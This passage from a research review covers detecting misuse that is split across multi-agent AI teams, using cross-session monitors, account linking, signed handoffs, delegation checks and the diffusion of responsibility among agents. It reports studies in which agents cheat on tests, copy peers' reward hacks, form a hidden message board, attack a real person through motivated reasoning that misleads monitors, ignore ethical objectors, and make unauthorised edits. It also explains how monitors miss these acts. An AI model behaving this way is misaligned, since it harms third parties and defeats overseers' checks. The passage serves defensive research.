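A simpler design would give one judge every message from every session. Azarafrooz (2026) tested this in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* and found that the judge's recall fell by about half when the attacks were rewritten so that no single session looked harmful, even though all the text fit easily in its context. A judge that saw only a ranked selection of 50 fragments held up better. The study used 54 scenarios in each condition, one family of models and unrefined prompts, so the size of the difference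 is uncertain. But the result agrees with Hu and Wang's finding that a monitor can have every part of an attack and still not recognize it.

### Linking accounts in a real investigation

Companies can also link accounts using evidence from outside the conversations. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It says they did this for distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

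A prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks ordinary on its own, but not when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic noticed shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It traced the three campaigns to their sources through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors.

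A monitor can use links like these to group accounts without relying on how suspicious their messages look. However, the campaigns were much easier to spot than the pursuer, who needs only four requests and has no reason to repeat them.

The case also shows how grouping accounts can implicate innocent users. The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A monitor that treated the reseller's whole network as one user would have attributed the campaign to those customers too.

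### Privacy and wrongly linked users

A stateful monitor must keep records of people who have done nothing wrong, because nobody knows in advance which request will matter. Someone preparing to escape a violent partner might ask an agent to compare towns and plan a journey. Those requests resemble those a pursuer would make, so the monitor could put them in the same cluster, where a reviewer, or anyone who broke into the system, could read them.

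Deleting records sooner reduces this risk but makes the monitor less useful. If a company keeps conversations for 30 days and the parts of a job arrive over three months, the monitor never has all the parts at once.

Linking accounts can reveal who uses them. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers by examining request metadata. The same method could identify customers who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

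A user wrongly linked to others may also have no way to understand the mistake. Brown and colleagues' monitor can refuse a request partly because of what strangers wrote, and the company could hardly show the user those conversations. Liao and colleagues warn that their method can lead to wrongful blocking when it combines unrelated requests into something that looks harmful. They present it as a way to select cases for attention, not as a complete defence, and say that any company using it would have to settle questions of consent, retention, access and auditing. Privacy also limits the research, because they don't have the customer logs needed to measure how common divided misuse is.

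*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026), which is not about AI agents, suggests a way to reduce these drawbacks. Its method looks for distortions in aggregate data, without using identities, and fixes the strength of that evidence before checking which accounts took part and whether the same ones keep appearing. An AI company that worked in this order couldn't adjust its evidence to fit a suspect. But the method works only when the activity is large enough to distort the totals, and one stalker's requests would be too few to do that.

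### Work that no company sees whole

All these monitors assume that one company runs the workers. A user can avoid that company's monitoring by running some or all of the workers on a private computer. In one case that Mascellino describes, an operator switched partway through a job from a commercial-style model with safeguards to an uncensored model, which finished the work without objection. If a company had supplied the first model, its records would have covered only the work done before the switch.

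A user can also divide the work among several companies. If five companies each see two of the ten clues, each calculates a probability of 0.09 per cent, while anyone with all ten would calculate 86 per cent. In the example with two coins, a company that sees only one answer has no evidence. *Adversaries can misuse combinations of safe models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) describes this problem.

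The experiments provide little evidence about how to deal with this, because Isak and Dressman kept each job within one model family and one user ID. They suggest that payment methods, devices and internet addresses would be harder to vary between accounts than user IDs, but a company can't compare these with another company's records unless the two share them.

### What companies share

Some sharing already takes place. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about serious risks from advanced AI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

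The agreement covers weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats such as known attackers and the technical signs of their activity, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, which includes improving their monitors. The Forum had to design the exchange to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. It warns that companies will share less if they fear that it could lead to penalties or legal claims against them.

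According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged safety protocols, collections of jailbreaks and information about security weaknesses. The Forum plans to try sharing with AI companies that are not members. Neither document mentions pooling customers' conversations.

Anthropic separately shares technical signs of distillation campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Muncaster (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that the Open Secure AI Alliance announced another planned exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, in August 2026.

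These arrangements let a company warn others once it has recognised misuse. If it connects an internet address to a spying campaign, for example, the others can search their own traffic for that address. But when five companies have two weak clues each, none has a reason to send a warning. The pursuer may also never have misused an AI system before, so there may be no earlier warning to find.

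## Why agents that notice a problem do not always act

Suppose the journey worker in the running example comes across the court order while booking the trip. It could refuse to continue, warn the planner, mention the order in its report but plan the journey anyway, or say nothing because its subtask is about trains.

A harmful job can therefore go ahead either because no agent notices the harm or because an agent notices it and leaves the matter to others. Showing agents more of the job helps them notice harm, but it does little to stop an agent that has already seen the court order and carried on.

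### Diffusion of responsibility

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested why people who witness an emergency may fail to help. Each university student sat alone in a room and talked with others about college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and one of the recorded speakers began to have what sounded like a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85 per cent went for help before the voice cut out. This fell to 62 per cent among students who thought there was one other listener, and 31 per cent among those who thought there were four.

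Many of the students who stayed in their rooms were visibly upset, so they had noticed the emergency. Darley and Latané attributed their inaction to diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less obliged to act when others could act too, and may assume somebody already has. In structural secrecy, by contrast, the evidence never reaches the people who could act on it.

The experiment shows that each person becomes less likely to help, but the victim isn't necessarily worse off. If five listeners each had an independent 31 per cent chance of going for help, at least one would go 84 per cent of the time (1 − 0.69⁵), about as often as a lone listener.

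Later studies give more reason for caution. *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), a meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues, found the bystander effect weaker in dangerous emergencies. In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Philpot and colleagues watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten, and this was more likely when more bystanders were present. Similarly, a large team of agents could in principle be more likely to include one that acts.

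### One agent compared with a team

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. Two were programming tasks. In the other ten, a client asked for a business proposal, and the researchers modelled each request on conduct, such as discriminatory lending, that had led a US federal agency to take enforcement action.

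Teams wrote proposals that served the client better than single agents' proposals did but followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude less closely. On a sample of 74 proposals, a language model gave single agents' proposals an average ethics score of 0.85 out of 1 and teams' proposals 0.42. Human raters gave them 0.72 and 0.38. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect score, but about 78 per cent of the gap remained when the researchers excluded refusals.

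Agents with broad roles in these teams noticed the problem and raised ethical concerns by email. Agents with narrow roles, such as web searches or financial projections, raised no concerns, ignored the emails, and then left the objectors off later ones. If a worker refuses during execution, the other agents can therefore exclude it and continue the job.

In one programming team, a worker planned to test a news recommender in a way that rewarded misinformation, and asked a colleague to approve the plan. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the plan without pointing out the conflict.

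Most of these results come from Claude Opus 4.1. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on one programming task, but stayed at 0.14 on the other. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two GPT models, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly even when it worked alone.

### The sepsis classifier

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reran these kinds of tasks with five Claude models to find out what causes the gap. For the programming tasks, a planner divided the work among eight workers, who wrote to a shared folder but could not message one another.

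In the first task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, but a missed case of sepsis is fatal. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

No program can both catch 95 per cent of sepsis cases and stay within the budget. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Meeting the 95 per cent target means treating at least 27 people, which costs at least $1,445 per patient. A program that keeps to the budget can treat only 14 people, so it misses at least half of the cases. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how far to sacrifice one for the other.

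The safety score was the percentage of the 28 sepsis cases that the finished program caught. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, scored about 59 points lower as a team than as a single agent, which means its program missed 16 or 17 more cases. The drop was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

### Testing, discovering and fixing

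A language model then read the transcripts and recorded which of three steps any agent had taken in each run: testing, discovering and fixing. Testing meant running the assembled program on real data and looking at the results. Discovering meant seeing that the program failed patients, for example by missing most cases of sepsis. Fixing meant trying to correct the failure, either directly or by asking another agent to.

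Mythos Preview teams tested less often than single agents, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they discovered. A run counted if any agent did these things, so nine agents together were less likely to do them than one agent alone. Among the agents that didn't try to fix the harm, some argued that it didn't need fixing, some said that a colleague should deal with it, and some ignored it.

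Srinivasan and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap these behaviours account for. They estimated the single agent's average advantage over a team across all five models, first without adjustment and then adjusting for whether each run included testing. They repeated this for discovering and fixing. If teams score worse because they do these things less, the adjustment should shrink the advantage towards zero.

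| Adjusted for | Sepsis: single agent's advantage (points) | Recommender: single agent's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The model only | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Testing | 18.4 | 11.3 |
| Testing and discovering | 16.8 | 11.3 |
| Testing, discovering and fixing | 3.9 | 10.4 |

On the sepsis task, the three behaviours account for 84 per cent of the gap ((24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1). For Mythos Preview alone, they account for 79 per cent.

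The largest drop comes when fixing is added to the calculation, which suggests that failing to act mattered more than failing to discover. But an agent can fix only what it has discovered, so the measure of fixing also partly captures discovery. In a clearer comparison from the same analysis, runs in which an agent tested the program and discovered harm, but nobody tried to fix it, scored about 8 points lower than runs with none of these three behaviours. Runs that also included an attempted fix scored about 28 points higher than runs with none. Discovery without an attempted fix did not help, though the lower score may be partly because harm is easier to see in a bad program.

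The 84 per cent is not a causal estimate. The researchers assigned runs to a single agent or a team, but they didn't assign testing or fixing. A team that happened to give more weight to patients' interests might have both tested more and written a more cautious program. The model that read the transcripts also had each run's final score, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support each judgement with a quotation.

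The second programming task was a news recommender that had to choose 50 articles from 90 articles, half of which were misinformation. The instructions were to include at most 5 per cent misinformation and reach at least 5 million views, although the 50 most-viewed articles had only about 4.3 million in total. The safety score for this task was the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

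Testing, discovering and fixing account for only 16 per cent of the gap on the recommender, and even that could be due to chance. An agent discovered the harm in an average of 7 per cent of team runs, compared with 27 per cent on the sepsis task. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation of the sepsis results but a weak one of the recommender results. The models also ranked differently on the two tasks, so a model's result on one was a poor guide to its result on the other. On the recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

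### Which remedies worked

Srinivasan and colleagues also changed how the teams worked. They tried three forms of peer review, in which each worker had its own reviewer, the workers reviewed one another, or the planner reviewed everything. In further versions, they told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. They gave other teams a group chat. None of these changes reliably restored the single agent's safety score on either programming task.

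Telling every worker that it was personally responsible for the system's safety didn't reliably work either, and neither did telling workers to report concerns to the planner. Making one worker the safety lead helped more. That worker was responsible for the finished system and was allowed to change any file. Some planners were also told to write a safety specification before dividing the work, so that every worker could read what the whole system had to achieve. The table shows the average gain over an ordinary team, in points.

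| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The combination was the most reliable remedy. On the sepsis task, it restored safety to the single agent's level with every model. On the recommender task, it came within a few points of that level with every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points short.

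The safety lead and the specification seem to work differently. Testing, discovering and fixing account for 76 per cent of the lead's gain on the sepsis task, but only 6 per cent of the specification's. The lead evidently checked the finished program and corrected it, whereas the specification probably made each worker more cautious in its own part of the work. This may be why the two together did better than either alone.

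The remedies also worked on the consulting tasks, where an ethics lead with authority over the team replaced the safety lead. With Opus 4.1, a team with an ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent, and adding a written specification raised the team's score further. The objectors that Shen and colleagues observed had also raised ethical concerns, but their teammates could ignore them.

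### From unsafe work to misuse

Most of these tasks have no malicious user. A hospital that wants to save money also wants its patients to live, so a safety lead that improves the sepsis program is still doing what the user asked. If the user were malicious, an agent in the same role would have to stop the task, and it may be less willing to do so than to correct a colleague's code.

The sepsis team also knew what harm to look for and had labelled records to measure it. The pursuer's workers have no such measure, and the planner's specification might describe the job as a surprise visit. A lead that trusted that description would have authority but lack the evidence to use it well.

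Some of the consulting requests come closer to misuse, such as those for help with predatory lending, evading sanctions or manipulating opinion before an election. But those clients are fairly open about what they want, and the pursuer would not be. The claim that diffusion of responsibility contributes to misuse is therefore an inference, though a plausible one, since a worker that leaves a failing program to its colleagues might well leave a court order to the planner. Developers also usually want agents to stay within their assigned subtasks, because an agent that interferes with other agents' work can itself do damage.

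### Calling an attack harmful and attacking anyway

An agent can fail to act on what it seems to know even when it works alone and has no colleagues to leave the problem to. The UK AI Security Institute saw this after a July 2026 test in which models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network but also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and described the project's maintainer as a simulated persona.

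Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run without internet access, starting just before the model submitted the code. They edited the summary of earlier work in its context, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In some replays the model continued its task, and in others the researchers asked it directly about the attack.

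With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays in which it resumed the task. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked, but its reasoning showed more awareness that someone might be testing its alignment. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, the contradiction was clear in just three models.

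The question draws attention to harm, so these answers don't prove that the attacking model had reached the same judgement and ignored it. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the others, the model may have had the evidence and never considered it.

When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often reasoned badly. It treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found favored the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the attack continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded models for completing tasks, but they didn't know enough about the training to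 confirm it.

Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor that reads a worker's reasoning may similarly accept the worker's excuse for ignoring a court order.

An agent may also stop without recognising the harm. The institute also ran 100 simulated security exercises and recorded whether models attacked outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, and when it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles. Opus 5 tried in 1 per cent of runs, and when it held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. A developer who counted only completed attacks could wrongly conclude that a model had shown good judgement when a practical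 obstacle had stopped it.

The replays involved single agents and no malicious user, but their results are consistent with Ma and colleagues' finding that models often carry out tasks they call harmful if asked about them.

### Taking other agents' conduct as permission

Agents that share files or messages can often tell what the others are doing, which the students listening in Darley and Latané's experiment could not. Seeing other agents carry on may make a doubtful action look acceptable.

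This seems to have happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. Anderson, drawing on an August 2026 talk by OpenAI researchers, describes how the agents set up a hidden message board and began to call themselves a swarm. One gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the attack.

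The agents' peers may have given them an excuse to cheat more than a motive, because an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these tests and was using models that refused fewer requests for help with cyberattacks, so the incident is weak evidence of how ordinary teams behave. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator is part of why they deferred to one another. If so, workers in other teams may tend to do the same.

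Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested the influence of peers in controlled experiments. Agents had to solve programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code to pass it.

When GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, it cheated 7 per cent of the time. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record that showed their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for Luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never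 cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Agents may copy a cheat in the record because its acceptance looks like permission, or because it shows them how to pass the test. The evidence supports both explanations. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so permission mattered. But most agents still copied the cheat even though they had reason to think it was unacceptable, which suggests they were also using it to learn how to pass.

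Detecting a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 workers that saw it went on to cheat.

Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially before the cheat had been accepted. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning in the team chat, and 2 after two warnings. Despite a warning, 82 per cent of agents cheated when the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label. Placement also mattered, as a note that an honest agent left in the record above its own code made almost no difference.

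The agents in these experiments all had an explicit rule against cheating, and the tasks were all programming problems, so the percentages don't apply to misuse. The mechanism could still affect a team working for the pursuer. If a shared file shows that the planner has accepted the career summary, the comparison of towns and the timetable, the journey worker may take this as a sign that the job is acceptable. This could help explain why sharing the full history of a job did not make the workers in Hagag and colleagues' teams refuse more often. It also suggests that a worker that finds a court order should tell the others at once, before the planner accepts their results, instead of leaving it for the final report.

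## Choosing where recognition should happen

A worker that finds a court order can warn its team only if the designers gave it a way to. The warning helps only if some agent or monitor can compare the order with the traveller's name and stop the job. The comparison matters because the court officer's team would find the same news report about the same person, so a check that stopped every job that turned up a court order would stop the officer as well as the pursuer.

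Designers largely determine where recognition happens by deciding in advance what handoffs contain, where to put checks and what agents may do for one another.

### What a handoff carries

The simplest handoff contains only the subtask, such as planning a train journey that arrives on Tuesday evening. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how a planner can pass part of the user's request to a worker, which then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The tool can confirm that a genuine worker made the call, but it can't connect the call to anything the user authorised.

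Teams also lose limits that the user stated openly. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 600 harmless office tasks in which the user had reserved some actions for later approval. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter but not fax it. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1 per cent of tasks. Teams with one level of planners did so in 2.7 per cent, and teams with three levels in 19.8 per cent. The deeper teams also had more agents and more handoffs, so depth may not be the only cause. If teams can lose a limit that the user wants every agent to respect, the workers are unlikely to learn of a purpose that the user would rather hide.

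A planner can add a sentence about the task's purpose to the worker's instructions. The worker can then judge that purpose, but only as the planner describes it, and the description may repeat the user's cover story.

A handoff can also carry a record that leads back to the user's original request. Several designs from 2026 use digital signatures, which are marks that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check. In the running example, such a record could work like this:

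1. Software outside the agents stores the user's message with the account and time, and signs it.
2. When the planner creates a worker, the software signs an entry that contains the subtask, names both agents and points to the user's message.
3. If the worker passes part of its subtask to another agent, the software signs a further entry that points to the previous one.
4. Anyone who later doubts the journey booking starts at the last entry, confirms each signature and follows the pointers back to the user's own words.

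*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a check that runs from the last agent back to the root. At each step, it also confirms that nobody has withdrawn the permission and that no agent has passed on more authority than it had. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), the software that runs an agent signs the agent's outputs, so the agent doesn't vouch for its own work. *DelegateGuard* (2026) makes the purpose part of the permission. Trusted software turns the user's authorisation into a grant that specifies the purpose, the data, the permitted operations and how far agents may delegate. Each handoff can narrow the grant but not widen it.

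Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, set out what such a record should help to establish. They compare an agent to a compiler, which must preserve the meaning of code when translating it into machine instructions. One of their four conditions, instruction integrity, requires every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user, so an action that traces back to a command hidden in an email would fail. The other conditions concern where data may flow, whether hostile text has distorted the agent's judgement, and whether tools behave only as described. None of the 11 existing defences that Qu and colleagues assessed fully meets all four conditions.

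Holding agents to the user's intent can protect an honest user well. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) checks each request against what the agent has already done in the session. Tying actions to the user's intent cut destructive outcomes from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent and manipulation from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent. The full set of checks also reduced useful work by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

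But the pursuer's job can meet all four of Qu and colleagues' conditions. The pursuer is an authenticated user, every action follows from their instructions, and the tools work as described. The conditions protect users from other people, so checking them can't identify a harmful user. The record helps with recognising misuse mainly by providing evidence.

The usefulness of a signed record depends on whose words it contains. Suppose the user asks where a former wife lives and when she is at home, and the planner tells the workers that the user is organising a family reunion. If the record contains only the planner's words, every signature is valid and the false purpose appears verified to each worker. A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that it is true. If the record also contains the user's words, a checker can compare the two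 and find the discrepancy.

Xu and colleagues tested a similar choice. One defence, which compared each action with the user's original request, reduced unauthorised actions with all six model configurations and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. Another defence, which passed a narrowing set of permissions down the chain of agents, blocked up to 54.5 per cent of the actions the tasks required and lowered completion by up to 36.3 points. The tasks were harmless and nobody was trying to mislead the agents, but the results support giving a checker the user's own words.

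Those words help less when the user lies. If the pursuer asks for help with a surprise visit, the record preserves the lie, which may still become useful if a later fact contradicts it. If the pursuer runs the planner on a private computer, the pursuer also controls the software that stores and signs the original request, so the company that runs the workers can vouch only for the subtasks it received.

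### Checks on delegation and return

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes checks on handoffs between agents in a commercial product. Claude Code used to ask users to approve most commands. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. The classifier also checks subtasks when the planner delegates them, and a worker's actions when the worker returns its result.

The delegation check exists because a worker receives the planner's instruction as if it were the user's message, so a monitor that looked only at the worker would treat any task from the planner as authorised. At delegation, the classifier can still compare the subtask with the user's request and refuse the handoff. The return check covers a worker that began with an acceptable task but then read a page containing hidden instructions. If the classifier finds a problem here, it still delivers the result but adds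 a warning for the planner.

The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, and the second reasons about the actions the first flags. Anthropic tested them on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out. The table gives the error rates in per cent.

| Classifier | Ordinary actions blocked | Real excesses missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
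|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Both stages | 0.4 | 17 | 5.7 |

These figures cover all kinds of actions, and Anthropic gives no separate figures for the handoff checks. Because the sample included only 52 real excesses, the true miss rate could be between about 10 and 30 per cent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic designed the classifier for agents that take too much initiative, make mistakes, follow someone else's hidden instructions or pursue goals of their own. Checking for the user's consent is the wrong test for misuse, because a user who intends harm agrees to every step. A classifier that applied this test correctly would let the job continue.

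The classifier also lacks the evidence it would need to detect misuse. Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from it, so that they can't influence it to approve an action, and withholds tool results because they may contain hidden instructions. But the court order reaches the career worker as a tool result, so a return check for misuse would have to read tool results. A designer could give that job to a separate model that can only raise a flag, although a hidden instruction might still prevent it from raising one.

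Better information improves these checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

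Error rates also depend heavily on the choice of test cases. In a stress test of auto mode that varied how much damage an action could do, the classifier missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. These figures come from a secondhand summary, besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, so they may be inexact.

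### Limits on what agents do for one another

A check on handoffs is useful only if the work passes through it. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that agents often help one another outside the approved route, even when nobody asks them to.

In their main benchmark, FavorBench, two agents called Alice and Bob share a software project. Each has its own tasks and files, and neither can edit the other's files. If Alice needs a change to one of Bob's files, its instructions are to ask a reviewer. The reviewer is available for the first two tasks in a run and unavailable for the next ten. Bob can still edit the file but earns nothing by helping. An edit counts as a favour if it goes beyond the file owner's task, makes a change the other agent needs, and has not been reviewed.

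Across four models, at least one favour occurred in 58.8 per cent of 400 runs. In a second benchmark, built from real open-source projects, at least one occurred in 95 per cent of 80 runs. About half of the favours in FavorBench were volunteered, meaning the owner acted on a request addressed only to the reviewer. Owners explicitly refused to help in 1.4 per cent of tasks.

In some tasks, the obvious change would break a service belonging to an absent team. A safe alternative always existed, but 43.7 per cent of favours on those tasks broke the service. Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always found the safe alternative, while the other three models caused damage with 25 to 75 per cent of their favours.

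Choudhury and colleagues then tried several restrictions on one model, GPT-6 Luna, with 20 runs for each.

| Restriction | Tasks with a favour (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 86 |
| Agents may send requests only to the reviewer | 61 |
| No shared message channel | 20 |
| Agents may edit only what their own task requires | 0 |

The rule about requests stopped Alice from asking Bob directly, but Bob still saw her requests to the reviewer in the shared channel and acted on them. Removing the channel stopped Bob from volunteering, leaving only the favours Alice requested directly. The rule about edits worked best. In the paper's notation, agent *j* may make a change *A* only if *W*(*A*) ⊆ *T*ⱼ, where *W*(*A*) is the set of files the change affects and *T*ⱼ is the set that *j*'s own task requires. Under this rule, however, the blocked agents finished none of their tasks while the reviewer was unavailable.

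The researchers also tried telling the agents which edits had broken another team's service. On trap tasks, this lowered the share of favours that did damage from 43.9 to 20.7 per cent, but the share of tasks with a favour rose from 77.5 to 87 per cent. That trade-off may suit a software company, but it is bad for recognising misuse because more of the work happens where the reviewer can't see it.

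The agents in these experiments had innocent tasks, so the study doesn't measure misuse. But in the pursuer's team, the journey worker might ask the career worker for the person's home address. If the career worker supplied it directly, a check that examined only the planner's handoffs would miss the exchange. A rule that limits workers to their own subtasks would prevent this, but it should restrict only actions and data. If it also restricted warnings, the career worker couldn't report the court order. A safety lead needs an exception because its job is to correct other agents' work. Because agents readily worked around an absent reviewer, the software should hold a job whenever its check is unavailable.

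### One checkpoint or many

Suppose a team has ten checks. Each catches 20 per cent of misuse and wrongly stops 2 per cent of honest jobs. If any check can stop a job and their errors are independent, then together they achieve

recall = 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent

false-positive rate = 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

If all ten make their errors on the same cases, the figures stay at 20 and 2 per cent, the same as with only one.

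Stopping 18 per cent of honest jobs is a serious drawback when misuse is rare. If one job in 1,000 is harmful, only about one in 100 of the jobs that a single check stops will be harmful. With ten independent checks, that share falls to about one in 200.

Requiring two flags before stopping a job works much better. The chance that at least two of the ten checks flag a harmful job is 62 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹). The same calculation gives 1.6 per cent for an honest job.

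| Arrangement | Misuse caught (%) | Honest jobs stopped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 20 | 2 |
| Ten independent checks, one flag stops the job | 89 | 18 |
| Ten independent checks, two flags stop the job | 62 | 1.6 |
| Ten checks that err on the same cases, either rule | 20 | 2 |

With the two-flag rule, ten independent checks catch three times as much misuse as one check and stop fewer honest jobs. But the software has to store the first flag until a second one arrives, and by then the job may be nearly finished.

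In practice, checks are rarely independent. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one of each tester's permission prompts with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, and auto mode blocked 937. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed, but would have caught about 16 if the two had erred independently. Adding a human reviewer to auto mode would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Testers also got worse with repetition, rejecting about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

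Checks that run on similar models share errors too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a study of more than 350 language models. When two of the models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The report recommends using different models for different checks, which should help, though less than if the checks' errors were independent.

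More checks can't make up for missing evidence. Ten independent checks that read only the subtasks, which can be the same for an officer and a pursuer, will stop 89 per cent of each group. A designer would do better to use one check that has both the court order and the traveller's name.

### Telling workers enough without telling them everything

If every worker had all the information, each would see both facts, but four agents would then hold the new town, weekly routine and court history of someone in hiding. Any of them might include those details in a result that goes to the pursuer. Instructions to keep the details private are weak protection. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models leaked private information in roughly 40 per cent of meeting summaries despite being told not to.

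Their report recommends giving each agent only the data it may pass on. It also suggests replacing sensitive details, such as names and dates of birth, with placeholders. Trusted software then inserts the real value only if the recipient may have it. Both measures can hide misuse. The career worker doesn't need to know who is travelling, and the journey worker doesn't need to know about a court order, so a strict privacy rule separates the two facts that together would expose the pursuer.

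Placeholders could ease this conflict if the software always used the same label for the same person. Suppose the career worker reads that a court has barred Person 7 from approaching Person 2, and the journey worker books a trip for Person 7 to the town where Person 2 lives. A monitor could connect these facts without learning either name, but not if each worker used its own labels. The software would also have to determine when two mentions refer to the same person, and a mistake could stop an innocent traveller who has the same name as the former partner.

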